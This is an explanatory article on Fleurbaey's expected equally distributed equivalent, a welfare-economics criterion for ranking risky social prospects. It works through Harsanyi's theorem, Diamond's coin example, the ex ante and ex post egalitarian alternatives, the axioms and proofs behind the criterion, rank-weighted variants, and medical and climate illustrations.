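# Fleurbaey's expected equally distributed equivalent: ranking social risks by the fairness of their outcomes

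## Harsanyi's theorem, Diamond's objection and the rival ways to rank risks

The expected equally distributed equivalent (EEDE) is a criterion from welfare economics for ranking policies whose effects on people are uncertain. Marc Fleurbaey (2010) proposed it in *Assessing risky social situations*. For each possible outcome of a policy, an evaluator finds the level of well-being that would be exactly as good if everyone had it. The evaluator then chooses the policy with the highest probability-weighted average of these levels. When an outcome is unequal, this level is below the outcome's average well-being, so inequality counts against a policy. Axiom and theorem numbers are from the August 2009 working paper of the same title (Fleurbaey 2009).

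### Prospects and Harsanyi's theorem

A prospect is a table that gives each person's well-being in each possible state of the world, with a probability for each state. Here a fair coin decides what happens to Ann, while Bob's position is safe:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 0 |
| Bob | 2 | 2 |

An evaluator can read the table by rows or by columns. Ann and Bob are equal ex ante, before the coin lands, because each has an expected well-being of 2. But they are never equal ex post, because Ann is either above or below Bob in each distribution that may result.

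Fleurbaey assumes that well-being numbers are comparable between people and that a person's expected well-being correctly measures their interests ex ante. This gamble is therefore exactly as good for Ann as a certain well-being of 2, since the numbers already account for any dislike of risk she has.

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi asked what a ranking of prospects must look like if it meets two conditions. The first is that society, like each individual, maximises the expected value of some measure of how good outcomes are. The other is the ex ante Pareto principle: if everyone's expected well-being is higher in one prospect than in another, it is the better prospect (and if everyone's is the same in both, the two are equally good). Harsanyi proved that social value must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, up to a constant:

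W = a₁E(u₁) + a₂E(u₂) + … + aₙE(uₙ)

The proof starts from the Pareto principle, which makes social value depend only on individual expectations. Suppose a fair coin chooses between two prospects. Each person's expectation in the mixture is halfway between their expectations in the two prospects. Because society also maximises an expected value, the social value of the mixture is halfway too. A biased coin gives the corresponding weighted averages. A function with this property has no curvature, so social value is a weighted sum of the individual expectations plus a constant. If the evaluator treats people alike, the weights are equal.

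With such a sum, working by rows or by columns gives the same result. In the table above, the expectations add up to 2 + 2 = 4, and the column totals, 6 and 2, also average 4. But the sum doesn't depend on distribution, so one person at 4 and another at 0 is exactly as good as two people at 2. Harsanyi took the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015) recount in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty* that many commentators took it as bad news, because anyone who wants more equality than a sum allows must give up either the rationality condition or the Pareto principle.

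### Diamond's coin

Peter Diamond objected to the rationality condition in 1967 with a small example. An evaluator has one prize, worth 4 to whoever gets it, and can either give it to Ann or toss a coin for it.

| | Ann gets it: Heads | Ann gets it: Tails | Coin decides: Heads | Coin decides: Tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Diamond held that the coin is better because it gives Bob a chance. The utilitarian sum is 4 in every column, so it does not distinguish the options. Aversion to inequality does not distinguish them either if the evaluator looks only at final distributions, because one person ends up with 4 and the other with 0 in every case.

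The example is an objection to expected utility for society. The two options differ only in the Tails column, where one has "Ann 4, Bob 0" and the other has its mirror image. If these two outcomes are equally good, expected utility implies that the two options are equally good as well. Diamond concluded that the principle behind this step must be rejected.

The philosopher John Broome drew attention to a different comparison, which Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022) set beside Diamond's in *Accounting for ex ante fairness in ex post welfare assessment*. Suppose both people get 4 on Heads and 0 on Tails. Each person's expectation is still 2, as with Diamond's coin, but now they always end up equal. Someone who cares about equality of results will think this better than Diamond's coin, but the sum is again the same in both cases.

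### Equality of expectations

One egalitarian response, ex ante egalitarianism, keeps the Pareto principle and applies inequality aversion to people's expected utilities. Diamond advocated it, as did Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal later. It maximises a sum such as φ(E(u₁)) + φ(E(u₂)), where φ is a concave function, one that rises ever more slowly. If φ is the square root, giving Ann the prize scores √4 + √0 = 2 and tossing the coin scores √2 + √2, about 2.83, so the coin toss ranks higher, as Diamond wanted.

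The trouble starts when a gamble raises expectations and spoils results. Compare a sure (2, 2) with a coin flip between (4.2, 0) and (0, 4.2). The flip raises both expectations to 2.1, so ex ante egalitarianism ranks it higher, at 2.90 against 2.83. Yet the coin must fall one way or the other, and the same criterion, applied to (4.2, 0) as a certainty, gives it only 2.05. The evaluator would be choosing a prospect whose every possible outcome is, by the evaluator's own lights, worse than the alternative. (Someone with a milder aversion to inequality might rank (4.2, 0) above (2, 2) because its total is larger. A smaller bonus than 0.2 brings the clash back.)

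That breaches dominance (Fleurbaey's Axiom 2), the principle that a prospect is better than another if its outcome is better in every state. Fleurbaey defends it by arguing that the evaluator ought to follow the advice of someone who shared the evaluator's view of final outcomes and knew the true state. When one prospect is better in every state, the evaluator can work out that advice without knowing which state is true.

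Fleurbaey illustrates the point with climate change. Suppose only two scenarios are possible. In one, the extreme latitudes gain and the low latitudes suffer, and in the other the reverse happens. Either way, the distribution of well-being ends up much worse than without climate change. But because everyone may gain or lose, nobody's expected well-being falls. In the table's terms, the world moves from a sure (2, 2) to a coin flip between (4, 0) and (0, 4). Under ex ante egalitarianism this move does no harm, even though each of the two possible results is a disaster by the same criterion.

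An older objection has been easier to answer. Once Ann has won the toss, expectations are (4, 0) again and another toss would make them equal, so it seems the evaluator must keep tossing and never award the prize. Epstein and Segal replied that the evaluator should compute expectations at one relevant moment and let later decisions depend on what has already happened, so there is no reason for a second toss after a fair one. Their reply does not apply to the climate case, which involves only one decision.

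### Priority applied to final outcomes

The other response gives up the ex ante Pareto principle and keeps the rationality condition. Standard ex post prioritarianism maximises the expected value of φ(u₁) + φ(u₂) + … + φ(uₙ), again with φ concave, so that a gain counts for more when the recipient is worse off. Fleurbaey cites the legal scholars Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, as advocates of this criterion, which respects dominance. If φ is the square root, the coin flip between (4.2, 0) and (0, 4.2) scores 2.05 and the certain outcome (2, 2) scores 2.83, so the evaluator rejects the coin flip even though it gives both people higher expected utility.

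Now change the gamble so that Ann and Bob share one fate: both get 4.2 on Heads and both get 0 on Tails. No inequality can result, and each of them has an expected well-being of 2.1 instead of 2. By assumption the gamble is better for each of them. Standard ex post prioritarianism still rejects it, with the very same score of 2.05. So the penalty cannot be a penalty for inequality, of which there is none here. It comes from φ, which makes the evaluator more averse to risk than the people who bear the risk. Fleurbaey's objection is that a concern about unequal results cannot justify this paternalism where results are equal. (The EEDE avoids it by converting the sum in each state back into a level of well-being before averaging.)

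Several philosophers have defended the extra caution, arguing that people should be risk-averse when choosing for someone else. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2016), in *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, reply with a case in which one person, Io, will have either 60 for sure or an even chance of 40 and of a little over 80. If standard ex post prioritarianism uses the square root of well-being, it ranks the sure 60 above the gamble until the better result reaches about 84, although the gamble is the better prospect for Io whenever that result is above 80. They suspect that the defence of caution draws on intuitions about money. It is sensible to take $100,000 for someone rather than an even chance of $200,000 because each further dollar does that person less good, but well-being, on their measure, has no such diminishing returns.

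The reply is strong given their measure of well-being, which they build from a person's own idealised preferences among risks. They acknowledge that the question is still much debated, and a prioritarian who measures well-being differently can resist the reply.

Some economists have proposed combining the two egalitarian criteria in a weighted average of an ex ante and an ex post score. Fleurbaey rejects this compromise because it has the drawbacks of both. The basic conflict remains, and Fleurbaey and Zuber (2025), in *Universal social welfare orderings and risk*, describe three ways out of it. The first is to drop the ex ante Pareto principle and take the expected utility of an equally distributed equivalent. The second is to give up expected utility for society and compare people by the sure level of well-being that would be as good for each as the risk they face. The third is to let the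 utility functions that describe people's attitudes to risk also determine who is better off when there is no risk.

### Putting the fair chance into the outcome

The EEDE looks only at final distributions, so Diamond's coin-toss objection applies to it as much as to utilitarianism. Fleurbaey answers by assuming that the numbers in a column describe everything relevant about that final situation, including, if it matters, how it came about. If a fair toss is better than handing Ann the prize, then "Ann 4, Bob 0 after a fair toss" must be a better outcome than "Ann 4, Bob 0 by decree", and a table that shows both as (4, 0) omits relevant information.

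Broome counts having had a real chance as part of a person's well-being. If that chance is worth 1 to the loser, Diamond's coin leads to (4, 1) or (1, 4), while the decree still gives (4, 0). The coin is better in both states, so it is preferable by dominance. Having had a chance of winning is a fact about Bob alone, so Fleurbaey can include it in Bob's well-being while excluding society's aversion to inequality. Readers who find this artificial can restrict the theory to prospects that are equally fair. For example, if Ann has already won a draw and the alternative is a draw that has not yet taken place, indifference between the two makes sense.

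This sets Diamond's objection aside without refuting it. According to the working paper's conclusion, the objection "has been put aside", and a full theory would have to state fairness requirements explicitly and work out what follows from them. Broome's move allows for the value of a fair chance but does not determine how large that value is.

Letting an evaluator write past chances into outcomes also weakens Fleurbaey's own dominance argument. An ex ante egalitarian can then say that each outcome in the climate example is better than it looks because everyone faced the same odds. Fleurbaey and colleagues accept that dominance is much less constraining once outcomes include such information, and their version of it is weak enough to allow the ex ante approach. The remaining objection to pure ex ante egalitarianism is a moral one. To find no harm in the climate gamble, its defender must hold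 that equal odds beforehand fully make up for the ruin of half the world afterwards. Few people would accept that view of fairness, though it involves no error of logic.

### Attempts to count chances openly

Fleurbaey and colleagues tried to make explicit what the 2010 article had left implicit. In their framework, a person's situation in one state can depend on what would have happened in other states. One of their examples averages a person's actual and expected well-being. With equal weights, Diamond's coin yields (3, 1) or (1, 3), since the winner's 4 and the loser's 0 each move halfway towards the expectation of 2, while the decree still yields (4, 0). Any inequality-averse evaluator will then prefer the coin toss.

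The old dilemma returns once they add separability, the requirement that evaluating a choice can leave out the people it does not affect. Under the full set of conditions, a criterion that respects expected well-being wherever there is no inequality must be a sum of functions of each person's expected well-being, so it ignores inequality of results. They found an exponential formula that takes account of both kinds of inequality, but it violates one of their separability conditions, and the version that also respects individual expectations works only when well-being stays above a certain floor.

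Bardier and colleagues adjust the equally distributed equivalent for unequal expectations, working with quantities of resources instead of well-being. Their slides offer two families of formulas. The first multiplies the equivalent in each state by a factor that falls below 1 when expectations are unequal. If the prize is 4 units of consumption and every function is a square root, the decree is then worth 0.87 and the coin 1. The second gives more weight, inside the equivalent, to people who had worse prospects. This goes further than Diamond asked, because when two people end up with the same amount, it favours a small transfer to the one who had worse prospects, as compensation.

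Both families favour the coin toss in Diamond's example. There is not yet a basis for choosing between them, or for choosing the functions within either, and according to the slides the fairness principles are too weak to single out simple families. *CV S. Zuber* (Zuber, 2025) still listed the paper as work in progress in April 2025.

Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey reach the same end by a philosophical argument. They include each person's expected well-being at the moment of decision in the outcome. Each person then has two entries, how well their life went and how good their prospects were, and the evaluator takes the expected equally distributed equivalent over both. They count prospects for two reasons. A chance that comes to nothing was still worth seeking for the person's sake when the decision was open, and an equal chance reduces, but does not remove, the unfairness of ending up worse off.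 Unlike Diamond, they keep the rationality condition that his example was meant to refute.

Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey also suggest a way to find out how much weight chances carry. Option A is a lottery with an even chance of giving Gina 80 and Herb 40, or the reverse. Option B gives Gina 80 − d and Herb 40 + d for certain. At d = 0 this is Diamond's choice, and the lottery is better. At d = 20 both people get a sure 60, and B is better. The two options are equally good at some d between these values, and the larger that d is, the more weight a fair chance has relative to a fair result. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey would set it at a modest level, giving more weight to how lives go than to how they might have gone. They present this as an intuition about one case, but it provides a weight for chances, which Broome's move leaves unspecified.

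In 2017 the philosopher Jake Nebel raised a problem for counting prospects in this way. Voorhoeve (2021) gives a simpler version of the case in *Equality for Prospective People*. A mother will develop one of two equally likely conditions. Under one treatment, she will have Hal, with a well-being slightly over 90, if she develops the first condition, and Ian, with slightly over 30, if she develops the second. Under the other treatment, she will have Ian either way, with exactly 90 under the first condition and exactly 30 under the second. The first treatment gives whoever is born slightly higher well-being in both states, so Nebel concludes that dominance requires it. Voorhoeve chooses the second treatment when the difference is small enough, because the first gives Ian far worse prospects than Hal. He denies that this violates dominance, arguing that poor and unequal prospects make the outcome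 itself worse.

In Voorhoeve's supporting example, two patients equally need one kidney. Drawing lots takes time, and both wait in pain. If the first patient wins, both have fared worse than if the doctors had given that patient the kidney immediately, yet there is still some reason to hold the draw. The reasoning is persuasive here, but an evaluator who follows it will sometimes choose an option that leaves whoever exists with less well-being in every state. Fleurbaey made a similar objection to ex ante egalitarianism. Defending such a choice requires arguing that the loss is small and the gain in fairness is large.

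Toby Handfield's *Egalitarianism about expected utility* (*Ethics*, 2018) replies to an article by Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey on choices that affect who will exist. For possible people, that article counted expected well-being conditional on existing. Handfield argues that this measure of life chances does not consistently respect the ideas they used to motivate it, and that it cannot extend to populations of varying size without taking on the problems of average utilitarianism, the view that a population is better the higher its average well-being. On that view, adding a person with a good life makes things worse if the life falls below the average. Similarly, if someone would exist in only one state, with well-being of 80, their conditional expectation is 80, and adding an equally likely state in which they have a good life at 60 lowers it to 70.

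Voorhoeve's later article does not answer these objections. It considers only choices in which the number of people is fixed and every life is worth living, and a note sets Handfield's criticisms aside because the main ones concern changing numbers or lives so bad that it would have been better never to exist. Under that restriction, the comparison with average utilitarianism does not affect the treatment of Diamond's coin, since Ann and Bob exist however the coin falls, but it still applies where a policy can change how many people there will be.

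## How the expected equally distributed equivalent is built

Computing the EEDE for a fixed population takes two steps. The first is to find the equally distributed equivalent (EDE) for each state, which is the level of well-being that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the state's actual distribution. The second is to take the probability-weighted average of these levels. Aversion to inequality enters only at the first step, and the averaging adds no aversion to risk.

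### The formula

The economists Serge-Christophe Kolm and Anthony Atkinson developed the equally distributed equivalent (EDE) around 1970 to measure inequality. In *Evaluating risky prospects*, Bovens (2014) explains it by comparing it to a certainty equivalent, the sure sum of money that someone values exactly as much as a gamble. For example, a cautious person who evaluates gambles with a square-root function values an even chance of $16 or $4 at (½√16 + ½√4)² = $9, a dollar less than the average prize. Now suppose one person has $16 and another has $4. An evaluator who applies the same function finds this allocation exactly as good as $9 each, so its EDE is $9, a dollar below the average because of the inequality.

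Fleurbaey's leading example applies this idea to well-being, with φ an increasing concave function:

EDE(u₁, …, uₙ) = φ⁻¹( [φ(u₁) + … + φ(uₙ)] / n )

EEDE = p₁ × EDE(state 1) + … + pₘ × EDE(state m)

Here p₁ to pₘ are the probabilities of the states, and φ⁻¹ is the inverse of φ. For example, if φ is the square root function, φ⁻¹ squares its input.

Without risk, applying the inverse does not change the ranking. Squaring keeps numbers in the same order, so ranking outcomes by their EDE gives the same result as ranking them by the sum of the φ(u). The two methods can give different rankings under risk, when the evaluator averages over states. Standard ex post prioritarianism averages the φ-scores, which adds extra aversion to risk. Converting each state's score back to an EDE before averaging removes this extra aversion, because if everyone in a state is at x, the EDE is φ⁻¹(φ(x)) = x.

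*Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?* (Alexandrie 2023) illustrates the difference with a case that the philosopher Toby Ord devised as a counterexample to prioritarianism. One prospect is a gamble in which two people will both have a well-being of 4 or both have 100, with equal probability. In the other, one person will have 36 and the other 49 for certain. The gamble guarantees equality and gives each person an expected well-being of 52. With φ the square root, standard ex post prioritarianism ranks the gamble lower, because its expected sum of transformed well-being is 12, against 13 for the certain outcome. The EEDE ranks the gamble higher, at 52 against (6.5)² = 42.25.

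Alexandrie concludes more generally that a prioritarian who maximises an expected value must rank outcomes that are certain by the sum of the φ(u), but may apply any increasing function to that sum before averaging over states. Standard ex post prioritarianism averages the sum itself, and many writers have assumed this is the only option. Ord's case is therefore an objection to averaging the untransformed sum, and a prioritarian can answer it without giving less priority to the worse off.

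The shape of φ determines how far inequality lowers the EDE below the average. Bovens uses a family of functions with one parameter, γ, in which the evaluator averages u^(1−γ) and raises the result to the power 1/(1−γ). For an allocation of 16 and 4, γ = 0 gives the ordinary average, 10, and γ = ½ gives the square-root result, 9. At γ = 1 a logarithmic version gives 8, and as γ grows without limit the EDE falls towards 4, the well-being of the worse-off person. Fleurbaey (2006) had already included that limit in *Assessing risky social decisions*, an early draft that calls the EDE the "equal-equivalent". An evaluator at the limit maximises the expected well-being of whoever turns out worst off. These power functions require a well-being scale with a meaningful zero and no negative values. Fleurbaey's theorems cover negative numbers too, so the square root is only a convenient illustration.

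### Four prospects with the same expectations

In each prospect below, a fair coin decides the state, and Ann and Bob each have an expected well-being of 2. For every criterion that uses φ, φ is the square root. The criteria use different scales, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Prospect | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) | Utilitarian sum | Ex ante egalitarianism | Standard ex post prioritarianism | EEDE |
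|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 4 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2 |
| Shared gamble | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 4 | 2.83 | 2 | 2 |
| Ann's gamble | 4, 2 | 0, 2 | 4 | 2.83 | 2.41 | 1.71 |
| Opposite fates | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 4 | 2.83 | 2 | 1 |

In Ann's gamble, the EDE is ((√4 + √2)/2)², about 2.91, on Heads and ((√0 + √2)/2)² = 0.5 on Tails. The EEDE is the average of the two, about 1.71. With opposite fates, one person has 4 and the other has 0 in both states, so the EDE is always ((2 + 0)/2)² = 1, and the EEDE is also 1.

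Utilitarianism and ex ante egalitarianism rank the four prospects equally, because both depend only on each person's expectation, which is 2 in every prospect. Standard ex post prioritarianism distinguishes some of them, but it ranks the shared gamble and opposite fates equally. It scores each person's gamble separately and adds the scores, so the total is the same whether Ann and Bob win together or one wins only when the other loses.

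That difference determines how the EEDE ranks the two risks. Fleurbaey says the criterion behaves like an ex ante criterion when risk creates no inequality and like an ex post criterion when the final distribution is known in advance. In the shared gamble, the evaluator does not know what the distribution will be and has no reason to judge the risk differently from how Ann and Bob do. With opposite fates, the evaluator already knows the distribution and is unsure only who will get which outcome, which does not matter to an impartial evaluator.

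Ann's gamble fits neither description. Bob faces no risk, the distribution is uncertain, and the gamble's EEDE is still lower than that of a sure 2. Fleurbaey acknowledges that this verdict is the hardest of the four to defend, because Ann's choice does not affect Bob.

### The axioms behind Theorem 1

Fleurbaey also derives the criterion from general principles. Theorem 1 needs three axioms. The first is dominance, either as already stated or in a weak version with "at least as good" in place of "better". The second, Pareto for equal risk (Axiom 3), applies only to prospects in which everyone is equally well off in each state, as in the shared gamble. Among these, a prospect is better if it gives everyone higher expected well-being. The third, Pareto for no risk (Axiom 4), applies only when outcomes are certain. It requires that an outcome is better if it gives everyone more well-being.

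These demands are weak compared with Harsanyi's two conditions. Both Pareto axioms cover only special cases, and a decision-maker can respect dominance without always maximising an expected value. Fleurbaey's example is someone who minimises the probability of death whenever it exceeds some threshold, and otherwise maximises expected utility.

Pareto for equal risk is the axiom that standard ex post prioritarians reject. Fleurbaey argues that when each person would have the same well-being as everyone else in every state, the population is like a single person taking a risk, so the evaluator should follow their shared expected well-being. In *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*, Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025) were the first to derive standard ex post prioritarianism from axioms, and they proved that no version of it satisfies Pareto for equal risk. Their central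 axiom lets the evaluator ignore people unaffected by a choice, which an inequality-averse EEDE generally does not allow. The two sides therefore disagree about which principle to keep.

### The proof

The proof begins by showing that every distribution has an EDE. In one certain outcome, Ann has 4 and Bob has 0. In another, both have x. By Pareto for no risk, the unequal outcome is better when x is below 0, and the equal outcome is better when x is above 4, so the ranking must switch somewhere between 0 and 4. Two different values of x can't both tie with (4, 0), because the two equal outcomes would then be as good as each other, although everyone is better off in one of them. The switch therefore happens at a single level, which is the EDE.

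To compare Ann's gamble with opposite fates, we start with the gamble's EDEs, which are about 2.91 on Heads and 0.5 on Tails. We lower each by a small margin, say 0.1, to get a prospect in which everyone has 2.81 on Heads and 0.4 on Tails. Ann's gamble has a better distribution than this prospect in each state, so by dominance it is at least as good. For opposite fates, we raise the EDE instead. It is 1 in both states, so a prospect in which everyone has 1.1 for certain is at least as good as opposite fates.

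In both imagined prospects, everyone is equally well off in every state, so Pareto for equal risk applies. Everyone expects about 1.61 in one and 1.1 in the other, so the first is better. Together, the comparisons imply that Ann's gamble is better than opposite fates. The same argument works for any two prospects with different EEDEs, provided the margin is small enough, so the prospect with the higher EEDE is always better.

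The margin is needed because Fleurbaey does not yet assume that the ranking is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps. Without continuity, a distribution can be better than everyone having slightly less than its EDE, and worse than everyone having slightly more, without being exactly as good as everyone having the EDE. If the ranking is continuous, the margin is unnecessary and prospects with the same EEDE are equally good.

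The expected value in the criterion comes from Pareto for equal risk, which relies on the assumption that a person's interests in a gamble are their expected well-being. An evaluator who measured those interests differently would have no reason to average the EDEs. Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues (2026) point out that Fleurbaey takes expected utility for individuals as a premise. Their paper, *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare*, derives an expected-utility form for groups from a planner's preferences.

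In an appendix, Fleurbaey shows that none of the three axioms is redundant. Without dominance, an evaluator could maximise the lowest expected well-being in the population. Without Pareto for equal risk, an evaluator could add up well-being using the wrong probabilities. Without Pareto for no risk, an evaluator could rank every unequal prospect below every equal one, even an equal one in which everyone is miserable. An unequal distribution would then have no EDE.

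### What the axioms leave open

Utilitarianism satisfies all three axioms. Its EDE is average well-being, so its EEDE is expected average well-being. Theorem 1 rules out the two egalitarian alternatives, but it gives no reason to care about inequality. That reason requires a further premise about outcomes without risk, such as the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if the recipient is still the worse off afterwards.

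The axioms also don't require impartiality. An evaluator who counted only Ann's well-being would satisfy all three, with an EDE equal to her well-being. The formula with φ is also only one member of the class. As Alexandrie notes, ranking riskless outcomes by a sum of φ(u) requires impartiality, continuity, the Pigou–Dalton principle, a stronger Pareto principle and the assumption that unaffected people make no difference when there is no risk. Theorem 1 establishes only how to extend a ranking of riskless outcomes to risky ones, so two evaluators who accept it can still disagree completely about which distributions are good.

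### Weights by rank

With φ strictly concave, the formula is sure to follow individual expectations only when everyone is equal in every state. Fleurbaey thinks this too restrictive and singles out another family, the ex post generalised Gini criteria, which weight people by rank as the Gini index of income inequality does. In each state, the evaluator lines people up from worst off to best off and applies fixed weights that add up to 1:

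EDE = α₁u₍₁₎ + α₂u₍₂₎ + … + αₙu₍ₙ₎

Here u₍₁₎ is the well-being of the worst-off person in that state, u₍₂₎ that of the next worst off, and so on. An inequality-averse evaluator gives the worst-off person the largest weight, α₁, and each better-off person a smaller one. With two people and weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the four prospects in the table score 2, 2, 1.67 and 1.33. The order is the same as before, but the penalty for opposite fates is smaller.

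The advantage appears when a gamble doesn't change who is better off. Suppose Bob has a well-being of 1 for certain, and Ann has 5 on Heads and 3 on Tails. The EDE is 2/3 + 5/3, about 2.33, on Heads and 2/3 + 3/3, about 1.67, on Tails, so the EEDE is 2. If Ann instead has her expected well-being of 4 for certain, the EDE of (1, 4) is 2/3 + 4/3, which is also 2. Ann's risk doesn't lower the EEDE because she is better off than Bob in both states, so her weight is always 1/3.

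The square-root formula gives a slightly different answer, with 2.242 for the gamble and 2.25 for the sure 4. For two people, the square-root EDE is halfway between the average of their well-being levels and the square root of the product of those levels. While Bob stays at 1, the square root of the product rises more and more slowly as Ann's well-being rises, so a risk to Ann alone lowers the expected EDE even though she never falls close to Bob's level.

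Fleurbaey turns this advantage into an axiom. A prospect involves no reranking if no two people swap places in the well-being ranking between states, though they may tie. Strong Pareto for non-reranking risk (Axiom 5) applies to any two such prospects. If everyone's expected well-being is at least as high in the first as in the second, the first is at least as good. If at least one person's expected well-being is also higher in the first, the first is better. Certain outcomes and equal risks never involve reranking, so this axiom implies both Pareto for equal risk and Pareto for no risk.

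According to Theorem 3, a ranking satisfies dominance, Axiom 5, continuity and anonymity (swapping two people's whole prospects makes no difference) if and only if it is a generalised Gini criterion. The proof starts with prospects in which people keep the same order from worst off to best off in every state. Under Axiom 5, such a prospect is as good as giving each person their expected well-being for certain. The expected EDE must then equal the EDE of people's expected well-being, so, as in Harsanyi's proof, the EDE is a weighted sum as long as the order is fixed. Anonymity and dominance then let the evaluator rearrange people into this order in each state without changing the prospect's value, so the same weights apply by rank everywhere.

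Theorem 3 requires only that the weights be positive. They could all be equal, which gives utilitarianism, or could even favour the better off, so aversion to inequality must again be assumed separately. At the opposite extreme from utilitarianism, the ex post leximin criterion gives absolute priority to the worst-off position. The evaluator computes the expected well-being of each rank, compares prospects by the lowest rank, and moves up to the next only to break a tie. In the table, the lowest rank has an expected well-being of 2 in the sure prospect and in the shared gamble, 1 in Ann's gamble, and 0 with opposite fates.

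Theorem 2 derives leximin from the weak version of dominance, Axiom 5, anonymity and an extreme form of inequality aversion called Hammond Equity (after the economist Peter Hammond). Suppose one person is better off than another in every state. Under Hammond Equity, a change that lowers the better-off person's well-being and raises the worse-off person's in every state, without reversing their order, never makes things worse, however large the loss and however small the gain. Leximin violates continuity. It ranks a riskless outcome of (1, 1,000) above (1, 3), but the ranking reverses if the worse-off person in the second outcome has even slightly more than 1.

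Respecting expectations whenever ranks are stable is therefore compatible with any degree of inequality aversion, from none to absolute priority. The drawback of the Gini weights is that they ignore the size of the gap between people. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, moving one unit of well-being from the better-off person to the worse-off raises the EDE by 1/3 whether the gap is 3 or 300. The square-root formula makes the transfer more valuable when the recipient is in greater need, which is closer to what most prioritarians want. The choice between the two families depends on whether this sensitivity to need matters more than following Ann's expectations when her risk cannot change her rank.

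### A derivation from the impartial observer

Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2012) derived the formula differently in *Equally-distributed equivalent utility, ex post egalitarianism and utilitarianism*. They start from Harsanyi's other argument for utilitarianism, in which an impartial observer imagines not knowing which member of society she will be. She faces two lotteries at once, a real one over social outcomes and an imaginary one over identities.

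Grant and colleagues assume that an observer who knows she will be a particular person adopts that person's preferences. They also assume a form of the independence condition from expected utility theory, which holds for outcome lotteries whenever the chances of being each person are fixed, but for identity lotteries only when the social outcome is certain. Given two technical conditions that ensure enough conflict between people's interests, the observer must use the EEDE formula with some increasing function φ. If she is equally likely to be anyone, this is Fleurbaey's formula. Unlike Theorem 1, this argument yields the form with φ as well as the expected value.

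To make φ concave, Grant and colleagues add a condition they call preference for life chances. Suppose Ann has 4 and Bob has 0 in one outcome, and the reverse in another. The observer can face a life chance, in which she is Ann for certain and a fair coin picks the outcome, or an accident of birth, in which the first outcome is certain and she is equally likely to be Ann or Bob. Either way she has an even chance of 4 or 0. If φ is the square root, the life chance is worth 2 to her and the accident of birth only 1. An observer who always weakly prefers the life chance has a concave φ, and one who is always indifferent is a utilitarian.

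The derivation must restrict independence for identity lotteries to cases where the outcome is certain. If independence also holds when the outcome is uncertain, then, with at least three people and some further conditions on the variety of their interests, only utilitarianism remains. An egalitarian who uses this derivation therefore needs a reason to treat the two kinds of lottery differently. An older doubt, which Grant and colleagues attribute to the economist John Roemer and leave open, is that the whole device reduces social justice to prudence on the observer's part. In their model, a concave φ means that the observer is more cautious about who she will be than about what will happen to her. Someone who objects to inequality because of what it does to the worse off may not recognise that caution as their reason.

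## Objections from individual expectations and from unaffected people

An evaluator who maximises the EEDE will sometimes refuse a gamble that everyone expects to gain from. In the earlier coin flip between (4.2, 0) and (0, 4.2), with a sure (2, 2) as the alternative, Ann and Bob each expect 2.1 from the flip. With the square root, the flip's EEDE is 1.05 and the sure option's is 2, so the evaluator chooses the sure option. If the evaluator is acting for their benefit, overruling both of them looks odd.

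### Unanimity and ignorance

Fleurbaey replies that Ann and Bob agree only because neither knows how the coin will fall. Anyone who knew would see that the flip is good for one of them and bad for the other. Welfare economists normally give informed preferences precedence over uninformed ones, and here the evaluator can work out what the informed preferences would be, though not which person would hold which. Whoever would get 4.2 would want the flip, while whoever would get 0 would want the sure 2, so an evaluator who chooses the sure 2 sides with the person who would lose from the flip.

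*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012) develops this reply through a medical case. Two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them both with one of two medicines. The first leaves each child with a considerable visual impairment (utility 0.8). The second leaves one child with perfect sight (1) and the other with a severe impairment (0.65), and each child is equally likely to get either result. The second medicine therefore gives each child a higher expected utility, 0.825. But Teresa is an egalitarian, and she would choose the first medicine if she knew which child the second would leave severely impaired.

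Suppose each child has a guardian who cares only about him. A guardian who knows no more than Teresa will ask for the risky medicine. If Teresa knew that Bill would be the loser and his guardian did not, she could not justify the risky medicine to Bill by citing his guardian's consent. Nor could she do so if she could have found out without giving anything up and had not bothered. In fact she cannot find out who would lose, but she can infer that fully informed guardians would disagree and that, if she were fully informed, she would side with the loser's guardian, whichever child that was. So she should choose the first medicine now. This argument applies the dominance principle and explains why it should override unanimous expectations.

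The argument applies only to an evaluator who would choose equality under certainty. With rank weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the outcome (1, 0.65) has an EDE of about 0.77, below 0.8. With the square root, the EDE is about 0.82, so an evaluator using that function would give the risky medicine even with full information. The principle also does not apply to a gamble for one person, or to one in which everyone gets the same outcome, because an evaluator with full information would then choose different options in different states.

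Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve apply the argument to the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force's 2009 recommendation against routine mammograms for women in their forties. The Task Force had judged that for each woman the expected harms slightly outweighed the expected benefits. But screening would have helped the women with undiagnosed cancer, who were going to be among the worst off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a doctor acting as a woman's agent may have to follow her expected interests. They argue that public officials, who are also responsible for the fair distribution of health, should not treat the small expected gain to each woman from forgoing screening as decisive.

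The people at risk might be adults who ask for the gamble. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that autonomy protects only choices a person has a right to make, and that Teresa owns the medicine. This answers the objection in Teresa's case, but gives less support to a government that wants to stop adults from taking risks with their own property.

### If the world is truly chancy

The word "ignorance" naturally describes an undiagnosed cancer, which is already there to be found. It fits less well if the future is open, because then nobody could know the result in advance and the guardians are not missing any fact. Fleurbaey answers in a footnote that most practical risks come from ignorance, and that even in an indeterministic world a person who knows the final state knows more than one who does not. The first point is fair, but the second is weaker because no adviser could have had that knowledge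 when the choice was made.

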